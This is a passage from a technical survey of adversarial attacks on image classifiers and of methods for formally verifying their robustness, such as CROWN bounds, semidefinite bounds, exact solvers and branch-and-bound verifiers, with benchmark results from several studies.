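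Random probes take less computation but give less information. Measuring the slope along k random directions recovers only about √(k/n) of the gradient's length, the reciprocal of the √(d/s) factor in the previous section. To make a tenth of the progress of a true gradient step, an attack needs about 31 probes on CIFAR-10 and 1,505 on ImageNet, so here the number of passes does grow with dimension.

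Practical gradient-free attacks do better than this by exploiting the structure of images. The Square attack changes a square block of pixels at random and keeps the change if it helps the attack. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that gradient-free attacks mostly do no better than gradient attacks. They are still worth including in an evaluation, because a defence that disrupts gradients does not affect them.

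### Finding the smallest perturbation

PGD tests whether it can find a counterexample within one fixed radius. A minimum-distance attack searches for the closest counterexample, so one run per image gives an upper limit on robust accuracy at every radius.

The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 minimises the size of the perturbation plus c times a penalty for the input still being classified correctly. If c is too small, the perturbation shrinks towards zero and the input never crosses the decision boundary, while too large a c makes the perturbation larger than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the whole optimisation for several values of c, which takes a lot of computation.

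DeepFool, from 2016, is much faster. At each step it treats the network as linear, uses the formula for linear classifiers to calculate the distance to the nearest decision boundary, and moves the input there. If the network still classifies the input correctly, DeepFool recomputes the gradients and repeats the step. Each step needs a separate gradient for every alternative class considered, but a few steps are often enough.

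PGD can also estimate the minimum distance if an outer search varies the radius epsilon. In the UG100 experiment described below, Marro and Lombardi tried up to 30 decreasing radii and then 20 more in a binary search. This requires up to 10,000 gradients per image with 200 PGD steps at each radius, and up to 250,000 with 5,000 steps.

### AutoAttack and comparisons at equal cost

Results from custom attacks were hard to compare because each paper used its own step size, loss and number of steps. AutoAttack, published in 2020, replaced these choices with a fixed sequence of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that reduce the step size when progress stalls, one with cross-entropy and the other with a loss based on score differences. The third is FAB, a minimum-distance attack, and the fourth is Square. RobustBench, the best-known public ranking of robust image classifiers, is based on AutoAttack.

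The number of queries an attack needs depends strongly on the classifier. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. Across 13 classifiers, the average ranged from 192 to 7,006 queries per image. These averages are close to what would result if each image that survived the attack took nearly 10,000 queries and every other image took about 200. The same pattern holds for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so robust classifiers take more queries to attack regardless of image size.

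Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, gave 102 implementations of 20 attacks the same limit of 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. They tested five CIFAR-10 classifiers on 10,000 images and four ImageNet classifiers on 5,000. For each image they recorded the smallest perturbation that any attack had found, which gives a curve of robust accuracy against radius for an imaginary best attack. They then scored each real attack by

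(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A_best),

where A is the area under the attack's own curve, A_best is the area under the best curve, and A₀ is the area if no attack ever succeeded. An attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 100%. The best known distance may itself be too large, so the score compares attacks with each other and not with the truth.

Under the L-infinity norm, the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack scored about 97.5% on CIFAR-10, and a version that targets several wrong classes in turn scored 99.2% on ImageNet. An attack that takes a single gradient step scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10 in its lowest-scoring implementation. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

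Implementation details mattered as much as the choice of attack. Two implementations of the self-adjusting PGD scored 39.1% and 97% on ImageNet under the L-infinity norm. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the weaker one used cross-entropy and the stronger one used a loss based on differences between class scores, though they did not test the loss separately. In another library, the same attack used five random starts by default instead of one, and its score on CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm (the sum of all the changes) fell from 90.9% to about 26%. The extra restarts used up the budget before the attack could try smaller radii.

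No attack scored 100%, so a combination should do better. Scionis and colleagues built combinations for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Their algorithm repeatedly added whichever attack, restart or extra steps gave the most improvement per query. They chose the combinations on 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others. In the largest L-infinity combination, nearly three quarters of the queries go to restarts, while single runs end after at most 1,000 queries.

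At the radii for which AutoAttack is normally used, the new combination with 12,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers in the L2 norm. It lowered the upper limit on robust accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average, and from 20.3% to 15.5% on one ImageNet classifier. In the L-infinity norm at these radii, AutoAttack was still ahead by 0.2 points on average and used fewer queries.

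These experiments also test whether larger images need more queries. In the L-infinity comparison with 4,000 queries, the combination averaged 99.6% on the eight CIFAR-10 classifiers and 98.8% on the five ImageNet classifiers, on a scale like AttackBench's. With 12,000 queries, the averages were 99.7% and 99.3%. ImageNet images have 49 times as many inputs as CIFAR-10 images, yet the same number of queries came almost as close to the best known result. This gives no sign that the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension because the networks and radii also differed.

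Tripling the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries lowered the L-infinity robust accuracy of these 13 classifiers by at most 0.6 points. This small drop does not show that the attacks have found nearly every counterexample, because they all follow gradients through the same networks and may all miss the same ones.

The same caution applies to comparing two defences. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence after 4,000 queries if its robustness curve is already below that of an established defence tested with 12,000. More queries can only lower the new curve, but the established defence's curve is also an upper limit, and a stronger attack might lower it further. We can be sure the new defence is less robust only if its curve is below a proven lower limit for the established one.

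### How close attacks come to the true distance

Measuring an attack's error requires knowing the closest counterexample. Marro and Lombardi obtained it for thousands of images with MIPVerify, a program that can find it by using an exact optimisation solver on the network. They published the results as a dataset called UG100.

The experiments used 2,241 images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. For each dataset, three small architectures were trained in three ways: normally, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus measures that make verification easier. The 18 networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters and only one or two hidden layers, because exact solving would have been too slow on large networks. Their accuracy on unaltered images was 84% to 96% on MNIST but only 32% to 56% on CIFAR-10, far below the state of the art.

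They ran seven attacks on every image under the L-infinity norm and kept the closest counterexample. One of the seven was uniform random noise. The table shows how much each attack overestimated the true distance on average, using the faster of two sets of parameters. BIM is closely related to PGD, and the Brendel & Bethge attack moves along the decision boundary towards the original image.

| Attack | Overestimate on MNIST | Overestimate on CIFAR-10 |
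|---|---|---|
| BIM | 11.7% | 19.2% |
| PGD | 16.2% | 20.2% |
| Brendel & Bethge | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 22.6% | 17.4% |
| Single gradient step | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform noise | 522% | 1,618% |
| Best of all seven | 4.65% | 2.04% |

Combining the attacks was far more accurate than using any single attack, and the best single attack differed between the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, random noise needed a radius about 17 times the true distance to find a counterexample. Increasing the number of draws per radius from 200 to 8,000 reduced this only to about 13 times, roughly as the previous section suggests.

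Overestimating distances by 2% has little effect on robust accuracy at a fixed radius. If every distance were 2.04% too large, an attack at epsilon = 8/255 would miss only the images whose closest counterexample is between 7.84/255 and 8/255 away. But 2.04% is an average. On one adversarially trained MNIST network the overestimate was 9.5%, and fewer than half of the distances were within 1/255 of the true value.

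The fast attacks took about 8 hours on a desktop computer with a six-core processor and a mid-range graphics card, or about 0.7 seconds per image and network. The main study took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, just over one core-hour per image and network. That total includes the exact solver, a slower set of attacks, and test runs, so the two figures do not give a precise ratio of attack time to solving time. The attacks also helped the solver, which used their distances as a starting limit.

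MIPVerify ran out of time before establishing the optimum for 11.95% of the MNIST cases and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 cases, and Marro and Lombardi excluded these from the comparison. The exclusions removed 44% of the images for one CIFAR-10 network and none for three others. If the excluded images are also harder to attack, the reported errors are too low. As a partial check, the three networks without exclusions had an average overestimate of about 2.2%, close to the average for all nine CIFAR-10 networks, so the exclusions do not explain the low error on CIFAR-10.

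The errors were also predictable. A straight line fitted to the attack distances explained 99.0% of the variation in the true distances on MNIST and 99.8% on CIFAR-10. Marro and Lombardi corrected the estimates with such lines, chosen so that only 1% of true distances should be smaller than the corrected value. On images not used for the fit, the share was between 0.95% and 1.30% for 17 of the 18 networks and 4.1% for the other. But fitting the line requires exact distances for the same network, and nobody has these for large networks.

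UG100 therefore supports using attack combinations on small, shallow networks. Marro and Lombardi caution that the results may not hold for other data or for networks with other defences. A deep ImageNet classifier could have many more places where an optimiser gets stuck, and no exact solver can currently measure how often that happens.

### Misleading gradients and badly chosen settings

Attacks do worst when a network's gradients do not lead towards its counterexamples, a problem called gradient masking. A defence can cause it on purpose or by accident, for example by rounding the pixel values before the network classifies the image. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation returns a gradient of zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though the counterexamples still exist.

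Even a change that leaves every prediction the same can make the computed gradient zero. Suppose that "deer" is the frog's only serious rival and that a developer multiplies all the network's scores by 100. The margin grows from 1.2 to 120, but the boundary doesn't move, so the counterexamples stay the same. The gradient of cross-entropy has the probability of a wrong answer as a factor, and this probability falls from 0.23 to about 10^−52, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. PGD with cross-entropy then can't change the input. With the margin as its loss, PGD works as before, because multiplying the gradient by 100 doesn't change any signs. The second PGD attack in AutoAttack divides the margin by another difference between scores, so that the scale cancels out.

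Several results should make an evaluator suspect that the attack is failing:

- The attack does not reach a 100% success rate even with no limit on the distance. With no limit, the perturbation set includes images of every other class, so counterexamples certainly exist if the network can recognise those classes.
- The success rate stops rising, or falls, as epsilon grows. Every counterexample within a small radius is also within a larger one.
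- One large gradient step finds more counterexamples than many small ones.
- Random noise or a gradient-free attack succeeds on images where PGD failed.

These symptoms show that something is wrong with the attack, but the cause may not be masking. In UG100, the slower version of BIM found a counterexample, at any distance, for an average of only 92% of the CIFAR-10 images, while the faster version found one for every image. The slower version took 5,000 steps of 0.00001, so it could change a pixel value by at most 0.05. The faster one took 200 steps of 0.001, so it could change a pixel value by up to 0.2. Multiplying the number of steps by the step size would have revealed the problem. Partly for reasons like this, the slower set of attacks was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the faster set, with an overestimate of 2.21% instead of 2.04%.

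If masking is the cause, more steps won't help. The attacker has to work around the defence, for instance by replacing the rounding with a smooth function during the backward pass only. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over several draws, which multiplies the number of gradient computations by the number of draws. A fixed set of attacks cannot cover every defence. Scionis and colleagues warn that their combinations contain only gradient attacks and are unreliable for classifiers that obscure their gradients. AutoAttack also includes Square, which does not use gradients.

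### Counterexamples that gradient attacks miss

Attacks can also miss counterexamples on ordinary networks with working gradients. One remedy is to search the states of the neurons instead of the pixels, solving a linear program for each linear region as in the previous section. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) proposed an attack that optimises directly over these regions.

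Zhang and colleagues made the search more systematic with branch and bound. Their attack fixes eight neurons at a time as on or off, which creates 256 subproblems, and computes a lower bound on the margin in each. It discards the subproblems with a positive bound and continues with the rest, favouring those with the most negative bounds. Because an attack needs only one counterexample, it can search a few promising subproblems in depth, while a verifier has to settle every one.

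At the same time, the attack uses near misses, the points with the lowest margins that PGD found. If a neuron has the same state in all the near misses, the attack can fix that state. It also runs a local search from a single near miss, keeping those neurons fixed and using an exact solver to choose the states of the others. This local search contributed most. On the larger of two MNIST networks, the search from the top found 6 counterexamples alone and 31 with the local search.

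Zhang and colleagues tested eight networks on 10,000 images each. They first ran AutoAttack and two forms of PGD, each form with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, so it could compute at least 500,000 gradients for an image that survived. They then tried to prove that the surviving images were robust. Each row of the table excludes the images that the network misclassified before any attack.

| Network | Radius | Ordinary attacks succeeded | Proved robust | Undecided | Of these, broken by branch and bound |
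|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 G | 2/255 | 1,071 | 5,015 | 0 | not needed |
| CIFAR-10 H | 8/255 | 463 | 2,243 | 1 | not tested |

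The new attack broke 88 of the 3,200 undecided images on the first six networks. Each success took 36 to 167 seconds on average, depending on the network. A general-purpose exact solver with the same one-hour limit broke 56 and was usually about ten times slower. Square, with 7,000 queries and 20 restarts, broke only 7.

PGD had missed these counterexamples after hundreds of thousands of gradient steps, so even a very heavy PGD attack doesn't prove that an image is robust. But the new counterexamples had little effect on robust accuracy. The largest change was on MNIST B, where 32 of them lowered the upper limit on robust accuracy by 0.32 percentage points.

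On network H, the CIFAR-10 network from the first section, Tjeng and colleagues' PGD attack gave an upper limit of 23.48%. The heavier ordinary attacks lowered this to 22.44%, and the proofs put the lower limit at 22.43%. PGD's original error of about one percentage point therefore came from its settings, not from a basic weakness of gradient attacks. On network G, the ordinary attacks found every counterexample that existed.

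The same may not hold on every network. G and H were trained in a way that makes proofs easy, and UG100 could include only the cases its solver finished. An attack's error can be measured only where exact verification works, and attacks may well do better on those networks than on others. On network F, 1,181 images, nearly 12% of the test set, remained undecided after the branch-and-bound attack. Most may be robust, with verifiers too weak to prove it, or many may have counterexamples that no current attack can find.

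The branch-and-bound attack takes minutes per image, so it is best kept for images that are still undecided after faster attacks and a verifier have been tried. In the talk *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang reports that the attack is now part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. Zhang and colleagues do not intend it for large vision models, because it relies on the same bounds as the verifiers and becomes impractical where the verifiers do.

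## Proving that no counterexample exists

A proof of robustness has to cover every image in the perturbation set, including those that no attack would try. A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin across this set, and a positive bound proves robustness, leaving rounding errors aside. The fastest bounds take about as much computation as two forward passes but are often too loose to prove anything. Tighter bounds take more computation, and a verifier that keeps tightening them until it has an answer may run out of time.

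### Interval bounds

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show why bounds are loose. Let x₁ and x₂ each vary between −1 and 1, and let

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂,

margin = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 2.2.

The smallest margin is 0.2, so this network is robust. (z₂ exceeds z₁ by at most 2, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the second term exceeds the first by at most 2.)

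Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper limits for each neuron from those of the previous layer. Here z₁ and z₂ both lie between −3 and 3, so both ReLUs return a value between 0 and 3. The lowest margin that these limits allow is 0 − 3 + 2.2 = −0.8, which is negative and so doesn't settle whether a counterexample exists. The method treats the two neurons as independent, but ReLU(z₂) reaches 3 only at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where ReLU(z₁) is 1, not 0.

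The verifier computes the limits for a layer by multiplying the centres of the intervals by the weights and their half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. This takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, whatever the image size. But the error grows with every layer, so on a deep network the limits soon become too wide to be useful unless training has kept them narrow.

### Linear bounds

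CROWN, a method from 2018, tracks how the neurons depend on each other. It works backwards from the margin, replacing each ReLU with a straight line until only a linear function of the inputs is left.

If a neuron is always on or always off, its ReLU is already a straight line. An unstable neuron has a kink in its range, so a line can only bound it from above or below. If its input z lies between l and u, the upper line rises from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line is αz, with any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, ReLU(z₂) reduces the margin, so the verifier needs its upper line, 0.5z₂ + 1.5. ReLU(z₁) raises the margin, so the verifier needs its lower line, αz₁. Together they give

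margin ≥ αz₁ − (0.5z₂ + 1.5) + 2.2 = (2α − 1)x₁ + (α + 0.5)x₂ + 0.7.

The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find, because each input is set to whichever end of its range makes the result lower. With α = 0 the bound is −0.8, no better than the interval bound, and with α = 1 it is −1.8. With α = 0.5 the x₁ terms cancel and the bound rises to −0.3.

The original CROWN chooses these slopes by a fixed rule. Its optimised form, α-CROWN, improves them by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound whenever the optimisation stops.

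Even the best slope leaves the bound 0.5 below the true minimum. If the second neuron were always on, the verifier could use z₂ itself instead of the upper line. With α = 1, the bound would then be 2x₂ + 2.2, whose minimum is exactly 0.2. The instability of this one neuron is therefore enough to prevent the proof. For every choice of α, its upper line is too high by up to u|l|/(u + |l|), which is 1.5 here.

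### What one bounding run costs

Each backward pass bounds one quantity. The margin over each rival class needs its own pass, so CIFAR-10 takes 9 passes and ImageNet takes 999. Most of the computation goes into the hidden layers, because the verifier needs the limits l and u for every neuron before it can draw the lines, and each limit takes another backward pass through the earlier layers.

For a fully connected network with L layers of n neurons, a forward pass takes about Ln² multiplications. Computing upper and lower bounds for every neuron with CROWN takes about L²n³, which is Ln times as many. Since the network has Ln neurons, a full CROWN run takes roughly as much arithmetic as one forward pass per neuron. Convolutional layers need less, because each neuron depends on only a small part of the previous layer.

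Graphics processors carry out many of these passes at once, so the running time can still be short. On the MNIST network in *E-Globe*, CROWN took about 2 milliseconds per image at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. α-CROWN took 112 milliseconds, because it recomputes the bounds each time it adjusts the slopes. These adjustments reduced the average gap between the bound and the true minimum from 42.7 to 35.5. A shortcut that uses interval bounds for the hidden neurons and backward passes only for the margins had a gap of 68.0.

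Memory can also limit verification. VGG-16, an ImageNet network, has 3.2 million neurons in its first layer and 4,096 in its first fully connected layer. To bound those 4,096 neurons together, the verifier needs a coefficient for every pair of neurons from the two layers, which is 13 billion numbers, or about 53 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Handling the neurons in smaller batches saves memory but takes longer.

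### Semidefinite bounds for the L2 norm

α-CROWN encloses the values of each hidden layer in a box, which fits L2 perturbations badly. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a ball of radius 1 allows the values to add up to at most 64. The smallest box around that ball allows 4,096, since every value can be 1 at the same time. The corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, so the mismatch grows with the width of the layer.

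Semidefinite programming keeps more information about how neuron values depend on each other. It adds a variable for the product of every two neuron values and requires the matrix of these products to be positive semidefinite, a condition that all actual products satisfy. A limit on the sum of squares, such as an L2 radius, then becomes a linear constraint. But 10,000 neurons have about 50 million such products. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit for these verifiers at about 10,000 neurons, while linear bounds scale to networks with millions.

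SDP-CROWN (2025) combines the two approaches. It encloses each layer's possible values in both a box and an ellipsoid, and uses semidefinite theory to derive a formula for bounding lines that hold where the two overlap. The verifier can then run its usual backward passes. The method's weakness is that the ellipsoid's axes must line up with the individual neurons. Multiplying by the weights usually tilts the ellipsoid, so SDP-CROWN has to enclose it in a larger one that is aligned. The method works well mainly on Lipschitz-regularised networks, whose training limits how much they can amplify a change in the input.

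Its successor, the affine-image version, keeps the tilted shape by storing the earlier ellipsoid together with the weights. Using this form directly would bring back a large semidefinite problem. Chiu and colleagues instead require the diagonal entry in each row of a rescaled matrix to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. This condition is stricter but easy to check. In a convolutional layer with 4 × 4 filters, an input interacts only with a 7 × 7 neighbourhood, so most entries are zero. The new version also optimises the slopes that SDP-CROWN took from α-CROWN.

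The table shows the share of images that each method proved robust and its average time per image. An asterisk marks the Lipschitz-regularised networks. β-CROWN is a branch-and-bound verifier.

| Network | L2 radius | Upper limit from PGD | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | Affine-image version with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP* | 1.0 | 50.5% | 39% (49 s) | 32.5% (1.9 s) | 44% (2.1 s) | 49.5% (8.4 s) |
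| MNIST ConvLarge* | 0.3 | 84% | 0% (150 s) | 79.5% (33 s) | 82.5% (5.1 s) | 82.5% (7.4 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge* | 8/255 | 72.5% | 6% (139 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 70.5% (14 s) |
| MNIST CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98% | 29.5% (109 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 98.5% | 2.5% (147 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 75.5% | 24% (105 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
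| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 12.5% (122 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 12.5% (118 s) | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) |

On all 14 networks in the study, the affine-image version without any splitting proved more images robust than β-CROWN with a 150-second limit, and more than BICCOS, a stronger verifier related to β-CROWN. For L2 perturbations, a better first bound was therefore more effective than a long search with a poor one. The comparison provides little evidence about L-infinity perturbations, for which β-CROWN's boxes fit well. The networks are small by current standards, with at most seven layers, and the method supports only ReLU networks.

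### Exact methods

Reluplex, from 2017, was the first exact verifier to handle networks of a useful size, including the ACAS Xu networks. It extends the simplex method for linear programs. It starts without enforcing the link between each ReLU's input and output, then repairs violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only if the repairs keep failing. Its successor, Marabou, is still in use.

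MIPVerify, the program behind the exact distances in UG100, hands the whole problem to a general optimisation solver. For each unstable neuron with input z and output y, it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force y = z when a = 1, so the neuron is on, and y = 0 when a = 0. If a could also take values between 0 and 1, they would allow every value of y from the ReLU's output up to CROWN's upper line. Requiring a to be either 0 or 1 makes the method exact, but it also makes the problem hard to solve.

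Stable neurons need no such variable, so the difficulty depends mainly on the unstable ones. In *E-Globe*'s tests on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the exact solver's running time rose almost exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. With fewer than about 180 of them, it rose from milliseconds to hundreds of seconds. Many runs reached the 2,500-second limit. The figure of 180 doesn't apply to other networks. The harder of Tjeng and colleagues' two MNIST networks had about three times as many unstable neurons, but verifying it took just over two minutes per image on average.

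### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers use branch and bound with linear bounds. The best known, α,β-CROWN, works roughly as follows.

1. Run an attack, and stop if it finds a counterexample.
2. Compute α-CROWN bounds for all the margins, and stop if they are all positive.
3. Choose an unstable neuron in each open subproblem and split the subproblem into an "on" case and an "off" case.
4. Bound the new subproblems, many at a time, on a graphics processor.
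5. Discard every subproblem with a positive bound. Return to step 3 unless none are left, a counterexample has turned up or the time has run out.

In the two-neuron example, one split on the second neuron completes the proof. If the neuron is on, the bound is 0.2, as calculated above. If it is off, ReLU(z₂) is zero and the margin is at least 2.2.

Splitting on the first neuron instead does not improve the bound of −0.3. If the neuron is on, the margin is at least x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.7. This function has its minimum, −1.8, at x₁ = x₂ = −1, but z₁ is −3 there, so the neuron would be off and the point is outside the subproblem. β-CROWN, the bounding method in step 4, corrects for this by subtracting βz₁ from the function, with β ≥ 0. Wherever the neuron is on, z₁ is not negative, so the subtraction cannot raise the function and the bound stays valid. With β = 0.5 the function becomes x₂ + 0.7, which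 gives a bound of −0.3. The bound for the "off" case is also −0.3.

Recomputing the range of z₂ after the split improves the bounds a little. When the first neuron is on, z₂ can no longer fall below −2, which lowers the upper line and raises the bound to −0.2. That bound is still negative, so the "on" case needs another split. In the "off" case the bound rises to 0.2, which rules out a counterexample there.

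A verifier can also split the range of an input, but this helps less as the number of inputs grows. If a neuron depends equally on d inputs, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2d). This is 10% for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, so a few splits make a difference, but only 0.016% for CIFAR-10 and 0.0003% for ImageNet. Halving the range of every input of a CIFAR-10 image once would create 2^3,072 subproblems. Verifiers for image classifiers split neurons instead, because fixing a neuron as on or off removes all of its relaxation error, however many pixels it depends on.

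The number of subproblems can still double with every round of splitting, reaching about a thousand after ten rounds and a million after twenty. In practice, the verifier settles many of them early. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) reports branch counts for a CIFAR-10 network called Base. With BaBSR, a standard rule for choosing which neuron to split, the median was 52 branches but the mean was 63,474. A few images thus accounted for nearly all the branches, and the choice of neuron matters most for those images.

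### Choosing better splits

BaBSR uses the current bounds to estimate how much each split would help. α,β-CROWN's standard rule, FSB, uses these estimates to shortlist splits, then computes the bounds that each shortlisted split would produce. FSB takes longer per decision but usually leads to fewer subproblems.

Li and colleagues instead look at where the current bound fails. Minimising the linear bound gives an input that the real network usually still classifies correctly. The verifier measures how far each neuron's upper line is above the true ReLU at that input. Suppose one neuron has the range −2 to 18 and another −4 to 4. If their inputs at that point are 8 and 0, their upper lines are too high by 1 and 2. If both neurons affect the margin equally, the second is the better one to split, and the rule chooses it even though its range is much narrower. The rule ignores errors in the lower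 lines because α-CROWN can reduce those by changing the slope.

| Network | BaBSR, mean time (median) | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 9.8 s (8.1 s) | 7.1 s (7.0 s) | 10.3 s (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 25.2 s (4.4 s) | 30.9 s (3.0 s) | 19.6 s (3.4 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 40.7 s (3.9 s) | 29.4 s (3.6 s) | 26.1 s (4.4 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 8.5 s (0.6 s) | 9.6 s (0.6 s) | 8.4 s (0.7 s) |

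On the Deep network, the new rule cut the mean number of branches from 1,699 to 8, but the mean time fell by only 28%, because most images needed hardly any splitting under either rule. Its mean time was higher than BaBSR's on two of the four networks and higher than FSB's on three. The rule seems to suit typical images better than the hardest ones.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extended FSB's trial splits from one level to two. Because this is slow, they did it only in the first five rounds, where a bad choice affects the whole search. For robust inputs that needed splitting, they report average speed-ups of 15% to 24% over FSB in α,β-CROWN, though the mean times in the same table imply 8% to 22%. The number of problems solved, including those where a counterexample was found, rose only from 617 to 619 out of 1,072.

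The gains were larger in Marabou. On one set of problems that are not about small image perturbations, the number solved within 30 minutes rose from 30 to 47. One hard problem took 66 seconds instead of 538. An easy one took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2, and almost all of that time went to trial splits.

BMiner, the tool in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), saves time by not computing some intermediate bounds. The bound usually rises with each split along a branch of the search. If it has gone from −2 to −1 after five splits, BMiner predicts that it will reach zero after ten and tests the subproblem at that depth directly. On 500 problems, the better of its two versions took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network, and proved 373 properties instead of 364. In the worst case it took 16.7% longer. The tests ran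 on an eight-core machine, apparently without a graphics processor, so the savings may differ on the hardware α,β-CROWN was designed for.

Other work reduces the time spent on each subproblem. Zhou and colleagues' Clip-and-Verify uses the constraints from earlier splits to narrow the ranges of inputs and neurons, much as fixing the first neuron narrowed the range of z₂ above. In the first section's example, a faster update of this kind took 0.3 seconds instead of about 10. Davis and colleagues built on a version of α,β-CROWN that cites Clip-and-Verify, so their gains probably add to those from Clip-and-Verify.

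*E-Globe* tightens the upper bound on the minimum margin by using a nonlinear solver to find inputs with very low margins. If one of these inputs is a counterexample, the search can stop early. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01, the margins were on average within 0.0005 of the true minimum, compared with 0.17 for PGD. Reusing the solution from the previous subproblem made the solver two to five times as fast. The paper reports that the complete verifier is 100 to 1,000 times as fast as an exact solver, but this was measured on a single hard image, and the speed-up depends on how large a gap the user accepts between the upper and lower bounds.

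Saving 20% of the time makes little difference on the hardest inputs. If the number of subproblems doubles with each round, the saved time is enough for only about a third of another round. This may be why Davis and colleagues' faster search solved almost no additional problems. To solve many more, a verifier needs bounds that close subproblems several rounds earlier, as the affine-image version does for L2 perturbations.

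### Input dimension, unstable neurons and radius

The number of inputs has little direct effect on how long a linear bound takes to compute, because it determines only the length of a quick sum at the end of each backward pass. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, the search tree had 2,535 subproblems for an MNIST network with 1,024 ReLUs, but only 877 for a CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs and four times as many inputs. Image size was therefore not the main difficulty, though the networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that larger images are easier to verify.

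Larger images make proofs harder indirectly, by adding neurons to the network. Doubling an image's width and height gives the same convolutional layers about four times as many neurons. If the same share of neurons is unstable, the number of unstable neurons also quadruples, from k to 4k, and the worst-case number of subproblems rises from 2^k to 2^(4k). The backward passes also need more memory.

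A larger radius leaves more neurons unstable and increases the error of each one. If a neuron's input ranges from −r to r, its upper line is too high by up to r/2, so doubling the range doubles the error. Errors in one layer then widen the ranges in the next. On *E-Globe*'s MNIST network, α-CROWN's bound was on average 0.47 below the true minimum at a radius of 0.01 and 35.5 below it at 0.1. The tenfold increase in radius made the error 76 times as large, with the same 784 inputs. In the two-neuron example, halving the radius would raise even the interval bound from −0.8 to 0.7, which would prove robustness without splitting.

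### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose. The simplest method calculates the worst scores that interval bounds allow for each training image and trains the network to classify the image correctly even with those scores. This keeps the intervals narrow but limits what the network can learn. Training with tighter linear bounds has consistently given worse results, possibly because they make the training objective harder to optimise. Most of the best current methods combine the interval loss with a loss on counterexamples from an attack.

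In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a "teacher" network on counterexamples in the usual way, then trained a "student" with the same architecture to imitate the teacher while keeping its interval bounds tight. The table compares the two networks' accuracy on unaltered images and the limits on their robust accuracy under L-infinity perturbations. AutoAttack gives the upper limits, and α,β-CROWN proofs give the lower limit.

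| Dataset and radius | Teacher, unaltered images | Teacher, upper limit | Student, unaltered images | Student, upper limit | Student, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
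| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

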